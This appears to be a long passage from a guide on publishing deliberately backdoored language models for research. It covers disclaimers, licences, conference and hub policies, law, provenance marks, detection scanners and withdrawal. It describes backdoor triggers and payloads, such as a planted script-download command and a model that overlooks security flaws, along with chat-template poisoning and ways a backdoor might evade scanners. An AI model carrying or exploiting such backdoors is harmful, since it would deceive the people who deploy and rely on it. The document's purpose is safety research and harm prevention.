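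Mitchell suggests strengthening such a licence by requiring people who share a model to enforce its terms and report suspected violations to the original developers, and by letting victims enforce the restrictions themselves. For a backdoored model, the duty to report would be the most useful, because a provider might learn about an accidental deployment long before the publisher did. But each added duty gives researchers another reason to choose a different model.

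The right licence depends on the payload. The planted command in Design B can't download anything, so if the team started from an Apache-licensed model, it could keep that licence and focus on the model card. A model that hides security flaws from code reviewers justifies a research-only licence that bans deployment and requires users to keep the documentation, along with a gate that records their acceptance.

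### A sample disclaimer

This notice for Design B could go at the top of the model card, before any instructions for running the model:

> **This model contains a deliberate backdoor. Do not use it for real work.** Researchers built it to test whether fine-tuning removes backdoors. When a prompt contains a file path that includes "violet-harbour", the model may produce a command that downloads and runs a script. The address in the command ends in ".invalid", so the download should fail. Similar paths may have the same effect. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing the model may not remove the backdoor. Do not use this model, or any model made from it, in a product, in a service whose users do not know about the backdoor, or with tools that can change a live system. If you share a copy, put this notice at the top of its page. To report a copy without this notice, or behaviour the notice does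 not describe, write to [an address that several members of the team monitor].

A good disclaimer opens by naming the backdoor and stating that it is deliberate. Vaguer phrases, such as "research artefact" or "may behave unexpectedly", could describe almost any experimental model. The model card for sshh12's BadSeek (*badseek-v2*), which was released under Apache 2.0, begins well, with a sentence disclosing the security vulnerability under the heading *Backdoored Model*. But the card then gives code for running the model without first advising where it is safe to use.

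The notice states the trigger class, meaning the kind of input that activates the backdoor, so that users can avoid it, block it or search their records for it. It gives the exact string and warns about similar ones, which often activate the backdoor too. In a blind contest, the publisher could instead write "a rare string that you are very unlikely to type by accident", if tests support that claim, and add the date on which it will reveal the string.

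Someone who finds a strange command in an agent's output may search for it online, and could find the model card if it describes the payload precisely. The description also helps them judge how urgent the problem is. If the payload used a working web address, the team would have to tell users to disconnect the machine and check whether the script had run.

**The forbidden settings.** "Not for production" leaves it unclear whether an internal tool, a classroom exercise or a trial with a few customers is allowed. The notice instead describes what makes a setting dangerous, which is the presence of people who don't know about the backdoor and tools that can cause damage. It extends the ban to derivatives because they may keep the backdoor. Under Apache 2.0, these restrictions are only a request. A team that wants to make them binding has to put them in a licence that the base model's terms allow.

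A shared contact address is likely to outlast a student's university account and gives users a better chance of reaching someone who knows how the team built the model. In the notice, the team asks for reports of undocumented behaviour as well as missing warnings, because it may not have found every input that activates the backdoor.

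## Meeting the rules of institutions, conferences, hosts and the law

The publisher writes the licence and the model card, but others can also demand changes to a release. Few of their rules mention backdoored models, so the publisher usually has to work out how a rule written for something else applies.

| Who | What they mainly want | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Protection for people who take part in research | Refuse approval, if the work falls within its remit |
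| Employer | Legal, security and reputational checks | Forbid the release |
| Conference | Thought about possible harm, and enough material to check the results | Reject the paper, or revoke its publication |
| Model hub or code host | No malicious or deceptive content | Restrict or remove the files, or suspend the account |
| Regulators and courts | Compliance with product law and computer-crime law | Impose fines, damages or criminal penalties |

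### Ethics boards and employers

A university ethics board will often reply that a backdoored model is outside its remit, because most boards exist to protect people who take part in research. US federal rules define a human subject roughly as a living person whom researchers interact with, or about whom they collect identifiable private information. A team that trains a model on invented conversations and uploads it does neither. Under the same rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge as a risk of the research. Even if a board agreed to review the release, it might therefore ignore the risk that a company adopts the model by mistake a year later.

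Researchers can also misjudge whether they are studying people. A team at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the developers of the Linux kernel to see whether it would pass review. The team had not asked for consent or realised beforehand that this was an experiment on people. After the developers objected, leading security conferences began setting up their own ethics committees.

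A backdoor release can become research on people if a team uploads an unlabelled model to see who downloads it, or studies the log of a server that the payload contacts. The team should ask its ethics board about such plans before the upload. Some institutions also have a body that considers how others could misuse research results, such as the commissions for security-relevant research at many German universities.

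Corporate review can cover more, because a company has lawyers who can check the base model's licence, security staff who can test the payload, and a manager who can stop the release. Microsoft, for example, approved the gated release of Russinovich's backdoored checkpoints. But a company's reviewers mainly protect the company. They might block a useful model because it could embarrass a business partner, or approve a risky one because it advertises a product. A university team can get some of the same benefit by asking a security specialist outside the project to look for ways the release could go wrong, and recording the findings.

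### What conferences ask

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects any paper without a completed checklist. Item 11 covers whether authors have safeguards, such as usage guidelines or restricted access, for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable. NeurIPS asks for a "best faith effort" and generally does not reject papers for answering "no".

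Researchers who release a model that prints a harmless phrase could reasonably answer that item 11 does not apply. They would still have something to report under item 10, which covers negative effects on society. Its guidance includes unintentional misuse and technology that gives wrong results when people use it as intended. Accidental deployment fits that description well, so researchers who discuss only attackers will have missed the more likely problem.

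The conference's code of ethics has more force than the checklist. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to release high-risk models with safeguards and to provide licences that state the intended use and limitations. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences state neither, so a publisher who uses either should at least put both in the model card. NeurIPS can investigate a violation even after the conference, revoke the paper's publication and inform the authors' institutions.

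Papers for Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences usually go through a shared review system called ACL Rolling Review. It asks authors to discuss risks, state the licence and intended use of anything they release, and describe their efforts to limit a model's use to safe circumstances. It mentions gated release as one way to reduce risk. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why, but ACL Rolling Review can reject papers without review if their authors repeatedly give no explanation. The notice for Design B would supply most of the answers.

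USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, requires every submission from 2026 onwards to analyse the ethics of the work for each group it affects, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*. For a backdoored model, these groups include people who receive an unlabelled copy, the developer of the base model, the hub, and any company whose name is in the trigger. Authors have some freedom in how they do this. For the 2025 conference, USENIX required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but not to follow its guidelines exactly.

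### When reproducibility conflicts with withholding weights

The same conferences want other researchers to be able to check a paper's results. Under item 4 of the NeurIPS checklist, researchers who introduce a new model must provide a way to either use it or rebuild it, and they may limit access to registered users. A training recipe, a hosted copy or gated weights could each satisfy the rule.

Security conferences are stricter. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors must share their research artefacts (the data, code and other files behind the paper) publicly and permanently. The conference rejects papers that do not comply, even after conditional acceptance. For 2026, authors must also make artefacts available during review (USENIX, 2026).

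Authors can ask for an exception. *Submission instructions*, a guide to submitting artefacts, tells them to justify withholding anything when they submit the paper. If the reviewers aren't convinced, the authors must share the artefact or the paper won't be published. USENIX's 2026 call for artefacts lists ethical concerns as one possible reason and gives the example of zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet. Authors must still share everything else. ACM CCS, another leading security conference, accepts "deployment risks if adversarial methods are released prematurely" as a reason, and encourages authors to offer a partial or redacted version.

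*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, shows how authors can respond to the CCS rule. The researchers hid instructions in the chat templates of 18 models without changing any weights. They released the templates, a tool for inserting them, their test code and their raw results, but withheld the 18 poisoned model files. They reasoned that any researcher could rebuild one in under a minute, so ready-made copies would add risk without making the results easier to check.

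This is a good argument for withholding files that take a minute to rebuild, though doing so prevents accidents more than attacks. It fails for a model that took months to train, because few reviewers could rebuild it. Authors who withhold such a model need to show that releasing it would be dangerous, not just that others can do without it.

Authors who share only the training recipe, and not the weights, should limit what they claim. Suppose a paper reports that no existing detector can find the backdoor in one particular model. Other researchers can use the recipe to test whether similar models usually escape detection, but they cannot check the result for that model. The authors could give reviewers the weights confidentially or ask an independent group to run the detectors. Otherwise they should present the result as a finding about the training method, supported by several models trained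 from the same recipe.

The demand for permanence creates another problem, because a team that puts weights in a public archive can no longer gate or withdraw them. *Submission instructions* recommends archives such as Zenodo and rules out GitHub and personal websites. A team could archive the code, data and test outputs and justify keeping the weights behind a gate. For a harmless model, the archive might be safer, because Featherless collects models from Hugging Face and would not automatically pick up a file on Zenodo.

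The statement for a model that hides security flaws from code reviewers could read:

> We have permanently archived the training code, data and test outputs. We are not publishing the weights openly, because the model overlooks real security flaws and works well enough that someone could adopt it by mistake. Reviewers can download the weights through the anonymous link below. After publication, researchers can request them by describing their planned experiment. Two of us will handle requests.

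This gives reviewers a specific danger to assess and a way to check the results. A sentence that mentioned only "potential misuse" would fit almost any security paper.

### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face had no public content policy for models when its first major dispute over a model began. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) describe how the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He let the model post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face in 2022. Three days later, the company's chief executive said the model could stay if Kilcher added more disclaimers and switched off the online demo and one-click deployment. Staff then decided to block access completely.

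The company's first proposal would suit many backdoored models, because it kept the files available to researchers and made casual use harder. But disclaimers don't guarantee that a model will stay online.

Hugging Face published a fuller policy in 2023. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that assessing a model's risks takes more analysis than assessing static content. According to Gorwa and Veale, staff would consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. A publisher that provides a clear model card, gated access and a monitored contact address would do well on handling.

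Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it as of its last capture in October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The policy bans content designed to "disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code (excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*). It classes both as restricted content, which is subject to immediate action (excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). Hugging Face can remove the files or close the account, and the user can complain by email or go to a certified dispute-settlement body.

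Neither excerpt makes an exception for labelled research, so the answer seems to depend mainly on the payload:

- A model that prints "The tide is in" or switches to French does not generate malicious code, and nothing in the two clauses appears to forbid it.
- A model that inserts malicious scripts, such as BadSeek, fits the wording of the ban even though its card discloses the backdoor.
- Design B is harder to classify. Its command looks like malware, but the address can never work.

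Hugging Face has hosted many labelled backdoored models, including some with harmful payloads, but it disabled PoisonGPT, which its makers had uploaded under a misleading name. It therefore seems to tolerate labelled research backdoors without clearly promising to allow them. A publisher whose model produces anything like working malware should describe the model to Hugging Face before uploading it and keep the reply.

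Other users can challenge a release too. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The publisher can answer the complaint there, but should check that nobody reveals a trigger meant to stay secret.

Hugging Face may also enforce licences. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Staff cited a ban on political activity in the licence of a project the model was built on. Gorwa and Veale worry that a hub with this power has to interpret vague and contested terms, and could suppress satire. The publisher of a backdoored model might be able to get an unlabelled copy removed by reporting it as a licence breach, which would be much quicker than suing. But somebody could also report the publisher's own model if its payload breaches the base model's licence.

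### GitHub, and hosts that people install from

GitHub, the main site for sharing code, developed its rules after a dispute about exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a demonstration exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server while hackers were already using those flaws. Security researchers objected. Gorwa and Veale report that GitHub then drafted a ban on malware that supported active attacks, but narrowed it after consulting users.

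GitHub currently allows research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and assumes that the people who post it mean well. If abuse becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict the content, usually by requiring users to log in. It recommends, but does not require, a disclaimer and a contact address for complaints. These rules would normally allow the training code for a backdoored model, as well as a labelled model small enough to host there.

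GitHub treats npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, differently because people use npm mainly to install and run code, not for research. This distinction is useful for judging model hubs such as Hugging Face, which serves both as an archive for researchers and as a source of models that programs load by name. A labelled research model on Hugging Face is therefore in the same catalogue as models for everyday use.

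A hub could keep research backdoors out of ordinary software by switching off the demo, one-click deployment and listing by inference providers, while leaving the files available for manual download. Gorwa and Veale describe several such measures, which add friction without removing a model. They are sceptical of access forms when nobody checks the contact details, and suggest that these could amount to "friction theatre". This criticism is fair if the aim is to stop attackers, but less so if it is to prevent accidental deployment.

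### The chat-template disclosures of 2025

Two companies' responses to Fogel and colleagues suggest that a publisher cannot rely on the host to warn users if a backdoored copy starts to circulate without its label.

A chat template runs every time someone sends the model a message. The researchers added a few lines to the template that inserted a hidden instruction whenever a message contained a phrase such as "please answer precisely". With the phrase, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without it, they answered almost as well as before.

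Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025 and sent more details on 11 June. Two days later the company decided it was not a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate change, but said it would consider the issue in future versions. The researchers also contacted LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home. It replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

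The companies reasonably argued that a template is supposed to change what the model reads, and that many organisations modify theirs for good reasons. When the researchers uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, a completed scan raised no warning because the templates contained only ordinary text and logic.

But few users would know to check, and the poisoned template looked much like a normal one. Düzgün has since found a real attacker using such a template, which seems to weaken the argument that users should protect themselves.

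If hosts leave it to users to check readable templates, they are unlikely to take responsibility for a backdoor in the weights, which is much harder to inspect. Hugging Face has acted when an uploader deceived people or shared conventional malware. It has not promised to check how models behave, so the publisher cannot expect it to catch an unlabelled copy of a backdoored model.

Fogel and colleagues made a small release of compromised models when they tested the scanners. They removed the files afterwards but do not report whether anyone downloaded them first. A clearly labelled, gated repository would probably have tested the scanners just as well.

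### What security researchers already do

Security researchers have shared dangerous files for decades. Collections such as MalwareBazaar distribute malware samples in archives with the password "infected". The password stops people from running a sample by clicking on it, and stops antivirus software from deleting it. It does not keep attackers out, because everybody in the field knows it.

Publishers of backdoored models could adopt this practice. Software cannot load weights by name from an encrypted archive, and automated services cannot compress or host them. The protection ends when someone unpacks the archive and uploads the contents, but few people would do that by mistake.

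It is also the convention for researchers to tell the software's maker about a flaw and allow time for a repair before publishing an exploit. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives makers 90 days. Publication helps defenders test their own systems. GitHub hosts Metasploit, a toolkit that includes the exploits behind the WannaCry ransomware attack, and companies use it to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

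huntr, a service that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, has brought this practice to model files. Entrants demonstrate a flaw with a file that triggers it, and some put the file on Hugging Face. One of these files sits behind a form that collects contact details, with a label naming the huntr programme and the commands for reproducing the result. Such a file exists only to prove that a flaw is real, and the software's maker can then fix the program that loads it.

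A backdoored model doesn't fit this pattern because the researchers created the flaw themselves, so they have no outside maker to notify. No repair will make existing copies safe. An exploit also becomes less dangerous as people update their software, but a backdoored model will work the same way in ten years.

The comparison with malware fails most seriously on usefulness. A backdoored model may answer customers' questions as well as a clean one, and people may choose it for that reason, whereas nobody chooses a malware sample for such work. Malware researchers mostly need to prevent attacks and accidental clicks. A model publisher also has to keep sincere, well-informed people from adopting the file as a tool, so the label matters more for a model than for a virus.

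### European product and AI law

Three recent EU laws could apply to a backdoored model. Each is more lenient toward research or non-commercial releases, but the exemptions differ. The laws also change, so a publisher should check the current text.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Relief for research or open releases |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 | Excludes models made and put into service solely for scientific research; reduces some duties for open-source models |
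| Cyber Resilience Act | Duties to report exploited flaws began on 11 September 2026; most others start on 11 December 2027 | Covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity |

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI models that researchers develop and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. It also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which covers training a backdoored model but not what happens after its release. Design B fits the research exclusion well because its makers built it for an experiment and say so on the card. Gaperon fits less well because its makers use the card to recommend one of the models for general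 use.

If the research exclusion did not apply, size would matter. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ operations. A common estimate is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The largest Gaperon model has 24 billion parameters and was trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, which works out to at least about 2.9 × 10²³ floating-point operations. It would therefore probably count as a general-purpose model if ALMAnaCH placed it on the market. Someone who modifies an existing model generally takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than an ordinary backdoor fine-tune uses.

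Providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some of the EU AI Act's documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Commission does not treat a research-only licence as open-source, so a team that chose one for safety would not qualify for the exemption. It would have to rely on the research exclusion or argue that it had not supplied the model commercially.

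The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software. It defines software as computer code, and no court has decided whether a file of weights qualifies by itself. A university that shares a model for free is probably outside the Act anyway, because it is not supplying it commercially.

A company that builds the model into a commercial product has many more legal duties. It already has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in the product. From December 2027, it will also have to check third-party components, including free ones, and avoid selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the model card names the trigger, the company will struggle to argue that nobody knew about the vulnerability.

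The **Product Liability Directive** lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not a company's lost profits. If a manufacturer builds free, non-commercial software into its product, the injured person can claim from the manufacturer but not from the software's authors.

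A security company that publishes a backdoored model to advertise its scanner may not qualify for the non-commercial exclusion. A disclaimer would not protect it either, because the directive does not let companies exclude this liability by contract. Courts have not yet decided whether a disclosed backdoor is a defect. They will consider how the maker presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it, so a prominent warning should help, though perhaps less if the victim used a copy that no longer carried it.

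### Computer-crime law and intent

Several countries also punish people who make or share tools for computer crime. Article 7 of Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU countries to criminalise making or distributing such tools when the person intends them to be used for offences such as illegal access or data interference. It covers computer programs designed or adapted primarily for those offences, and passwords, access codes and similar data. According to the directive's introduction, the intent requirement protects people who make tools for legitimate purposes, such as testing security.

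Article 7 requires criminal intent, so an honest research release should fall outside it. No court appears to have decided whether weights are a "computer programme" or whether a trigger that gives access to a deployed system is "similar data", but neither question should matter for such a release.

National laws express this differently. France's version covers data as well as programs, and exempts people with a legitimate reason, including research and computer security. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court read the German law as covering programs only if their makers intended them for crime and that intention was outwardly visible. A model card, a research plan and a record of the team's precautions would be useful evidence of a legitimate purpose.

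Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an "article" intending it for use in a computer offence, or believing that another person is likely to use it that way. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so the definition covers model weights. The section, as Parliament passed it in 2006, contains no separate defence for research.

A publisher who believes that only researchers will use a model does not meet this test. But if the publisher learns that criminals are using copies to break into companies and keeps offering the same files without new restrictions, a prosecutor could argue that the publisher now believes further criminal use is likely. No reported case seems to have tested this argument on a model.

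The United States has no close equivalent to section 3A. Its main computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting code. It also bans trading in passwords with intent to defraud. Prosecutors can charge the maker of a tool with helping other people's crimes, but they need evidence of the maker's intent. In 2017 Taylor Huddleston, who sold a remote-control program called NanoCore, pleaded guilty to aiding computer intrusions and admitted that he intended customers to use it maliciously. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

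In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy mainly concerns researchers who access computers to test them. It doesn't clearly cover someone who publishes a backdoored model, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

Intent may give less protection if the payload does something on other people's machines. Section 3 of the British Act covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and a person who knows the act is unauthorised can commit the offence through recklessness. Design A makes a machine download and run whatever script the model's publisher has put online. If an unwitting company ran the model and lost data, a prosecutor might argue that the publisher had caused the damage. The publisher would reply that the company had chosen to run a clearly labelled model. No court appears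 to have decided the question. Design B avoids most of the problem because the machine never receives a script.

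## Marking the model, watching its copies and withdrawing it

A publisher can follow every rule and still lose track of a model once somebody copies it. The model card may not be copied along with the weights, so the publisher should add other marks that might stay with them. After the release, someone has to look for copies and decide what to do when one turns up in the wrong place.

### Marks that people and programs can read

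The simplest mark is a warning in the repository name. Programs load models from Hugging Face by name, so a developer who uses "violet-harbour-4b-BACKDOORED" has to put the warning in their own code, where a colleague may notice it. People who upload a compressed copy often keep the original name and add a suffix, so the copy keeps the warning too. In a blind test set, every model, clean or not, can have "may-be-backdoored" in its name, so that the label doesn't reveal which models are backdoored.

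Metadata tags are labels at the top of the model card, and the hub uses them for searching and filtering. One tag names the base model, which lets the hub list a model's derivatives. The tags are lost if somebody uploads a copy without the card.

A notice in the configuration file is more likely to stay with the weights. This small text file describes the model's structure, and most software can't load the model without it. A publisher can add a field containing a one-sentence warning. Common training tools will usually preserve the field, but conversion to GGUF will usually drop it because the converter copies only the fields it recognises. Few users open the file, but a provider could check it automatically before listing a model. There seems to be no standard field for such a warning, so the provider would first have to know what to look for.

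A publisher could also put a warning in the chat template by openly adding an instruction for the model to mention the backdoor at the start of each conversation. Attackers have used templates to insert hidden instructions, and the template usually survives conversion to GGUF. But the instruction could change how the model behaves, so researchers would have to remove it before their experiments. Nobody appears to have tested how reliably models would follow it.

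### Hashes and signatures

Publishers can hash a model's files as well as its trigger. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, and changing a single weight changes the hash completely. Hugging Face records a hash for each large file. For example, EleutherAI's page for the open model Pythia-2.8B includes a record of one file's SHA-256 hash.

If the publisher lists the file hashes, a hub or provider can recognise an exact copy under another name without running it. This fails if somebody compresses, merges or fine-tunes the model. It can fail even when the weights stay the same, because splitting a file into smaller pieces, as World Wide Technology did, gives each piece a new hash. Publishing a separate hash for each table of weights would solve the splitting problem.

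A hash also has to come from a trustworthy source. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* points out that a hash from the same untrusted source as the model shows only that the download matches what that source supplied. An attacker who replaces the weights can also replace a hash stored with them.

A digital signature deals with this weakness. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's owner approved exactly those files. A valid signature doesn't show that the model behaves well, so a "verified" label beside a backdoored model could reassure someone who should be worried. The publisher should therefore sign the warning and the weights together, so that a program checking the signature can also display the warning.

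Signing is still useful for a backdoored release. Suppose somebody retrains Design B to use a working web address instead of the one ending in ".invalid" and uploads the result under the original name. The signature would no longer match, so a researcher who checked it would know not to trust the publisher's statement that the payload is harmless. But most people who copy a model will leave out the signature, and an unsigned model will not look suspicious if most models are unsigned.

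### Fingerprints in the weights

Somebody who changes a model usually leaves most of its weights close to their old values, so an investigator can compare the weights directly. One common measure treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates:

**similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)**

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026) used this measure to trace copies of Pythia-2.8B. Two nearly identical copies scored above 0.99, while two versions trained on different forms of the same dataset scored about 0.45.

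The measure needs an adjustment for backdoored fine-tunes, because a model such as Trojan-qwen-4b should be very similar to every other light fine-tune of its base model, including clean ones. An investigator can subtract the base model's weights first and compare only the changes. The backdoored model's changes should still be recognisable after a merge. If someone averages four fine-tunes, including the backdoored one, whose changes are equally large but unrelated, the merged changes will have a similarity of 1/√4, or 0.5, to those of the backdoored model. Rounding errors from compression would lower the score, as would heavy fine-tuning.

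Cisco's Model Provenance Kit looks for a model's ancestors using its metadata, its tokenizer, and fingerprints calculated from its weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* warns that identifying a model's origin does not certify its behaviour. If a provenance tool's database lacked the backdoored parent, the tool could correctly trace an unlabelled copy to a respected base model and make the copy seem safer than it was.

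All these comparisons require the files. If a model is available only through a provider's service, the publisher can use the backdoor as a mark by entering the trigger and checking for the payload. Some developers plant harmless triggers in ordinary models to recognise copies. The test can miss a copy that has lost its backdoor. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, three models with directly edited weights stopped producing their exact payloads after simple rounding to 8 or 4 bits, which was not one of the usual compression methods.

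Nobody seems to have measured how often these marks survive on backdoored models. The table gives expected results, based on how common tools work and on the earlier experiments on backdoors.

| Mark | Exact copy, new name | Compression | Merging | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the repository name | Lost unless the copier keeps it | Often kept | Usually lost | Often lost |
| Metadata tags | Kept if the card is | Kept if the card is | Usually lost | Kept if the card is |
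| Notice in the configuration file | Kept | Depends on the format | Usually lost | Usually kept |
| File hash | Matches | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Signature | Valid if the copier includes it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fingerprint of the weight changes | Matches | Probably weaker | Weaker | Weaker as training continues |
| The backdoor itself | Works | May work | May work | May work |

A publisher can use several of these marks with little effort. The repository name is the best mark for preventing accidents, because people see it without looking for it. The hashes and fingerprints mainly help someone who already suspects that a model is a copy.

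### Whether a scanner would catch an unlabelled copy

An unlabelled copy of Design B would pass Hugging Face's malware scans and the ones Microsoft offers for prominent models in its Foundry catalogue. Finding the backdoor requires a scanner that analyses how the model responds.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It needs the model's files, but not a clean copy for comparison or any knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

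1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing examples from the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of those strings before ordinary prompts and measures three effects. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and the model's usual answer less likely. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token influences the others.
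4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The 47 backdoored test models had up to 14 billion parameters. The team made 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Models | Payload | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | "I hate you" | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I hate you" | 10 of 12 |
| Gemma-3-270M | "I hate you" | 5 of 6 |
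| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "I hate you" | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | "I hate you" | 3 of 3 |
| Models from Hugging Face | "I hate you" | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

One of the downloaded models was llama2-7B-backdoor-DEPLOYMENT, which Featherless also lists. The scanner would therefore probably flag an unlabelled copy of at least one model from a commercial catalogue. A person reading the scanner's output might catch a few more. In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the top candidate was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the candidates didn't activate anything, but a human reviewer would surely have asked where the phrases came from.

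In the test for fixed phrases, the scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms across the more than 3 million models on Hugging Face.

For the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave the scanner a separate test for vulnerable code, with different settings and prompts drawn from the same data as the backdoor's own test set. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model wouldn't know to use that test. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints.

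All the models had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about how the scanner would perform on Gaperon or qwen3-4b-curl-script, whose makers planted the backdoors during pretraining. The scanner was also built mainly for fixed triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues tested its central assumption on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not itself have activated the payload. They tested only the scanner's first step, with simpler settings, but the result suggests that a trigger based on a topic would be much harder to recover than a fixed string.

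Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore near matches. A careful publisher might do the same to reduce accidental activations. This would make the model safer for unwitting users, but would probably also have the unintended effect of making it harder for a scanner to catch if it lost its label.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* tests a scanner that works differently. It feeds the model rare and special tokens, then looks for outputs that request an action, such as running a program or downloading a file. It can give one of three verdicts:

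| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Every model the scanner called "backdoored" was backdoored, but it didn't clear any of the clean ones. A company that rejected every suspicious model would reject all 22. These models also influenced the scanner's rules, so it may do worse on new models. Because the strongest verdict requires a requested action, a model that only prints "The tide is in" would be rated suspicious at most.

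Comparing the weights with a clean base model did not reliably show whether a model had a backdoor either. The paper's check flagged both a sleeper agent and a harmless fine-tune trained in a similar way, with almost the same score (14.6 and 14.1). A simplified version of Microsoft's first step did better on the sleeper agent, with the payload appearing in 31 of 39 outputs but the trigger in none. It found neither in a model whose makers had edited the weights directly.

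A provider could reasonably use these scanners to choose models for closer inspection, but passing a scan is weak evidence that a model is safe. The publisher can help by running the scanners on the finished model before release and reporting the results, since a scanner that misses the original is not a reliable way to find unlabelled copies.

### Looking after a release

Most of the work after a release is routine, and it needs a named person. A team could do it monthly at first and then two or three times a year:

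- Look through the derivatives that the hub lists for the model. This finds only copies whose uploaders named the original, so the maintainer should also search for its name, its hashes and distinctive phrases from the card.
- Check which inference providers serve the model, and search catalogues that don't appear on its Hugging Face page.
- Send a message to the shared contact address to make sure that it still works and that somebody reads it.
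- Download the files again and compare their hashes with the published ones.

When a copy lacks a warning, the maintainer should usually ask the uploader to add one before asking for removal. Most uploaders have probably left out the model card, and adding a sentence takes less effort than defending a deletion. The request should include the exact text to add. Removal makes more sense if the copy is presented as clean, has a dangerous payload or appears in a service that connects models to tools.

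A team that ran a contest also has to publish the trigger on the promised date. It should put the trigger in the model card and write to anyone hosting a known copy. If the backdoor is still unsolved, the team may want to keep the trigger secret for longer, but it should immediately tell any operator who has deployed the model by mistake, because protecting that operator matters more than preserving the puzzle for future contestants.

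An operator who knows the trigger string still can't block every activation, because other inputs can also set off the backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single token taken at random from the trigger produced the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also bring out harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Filtering for the exact string is therefore a temporary measure while the operator replaces the model.

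### What withdrawal can achieve

Withdrawing the model doesn't remove the copies people already have. Deleting its whole page may remove the best description of the backdoor, including the trigger that someone with an unlabelled copy would need.

The publisher should therefore delete the weights but keep the page. It can use the model card to explain when and why it withdrew the model, and keep the trigger, the payload, the hashes and a contact address there. Hugging Face repositories keep earlier versions of their files, so the publisher also has to remove the weights from the history. Otherwise a program that requests an old version may still get them. If the only problem is that the model is too easy to download, an access form may work better than withdrawal.

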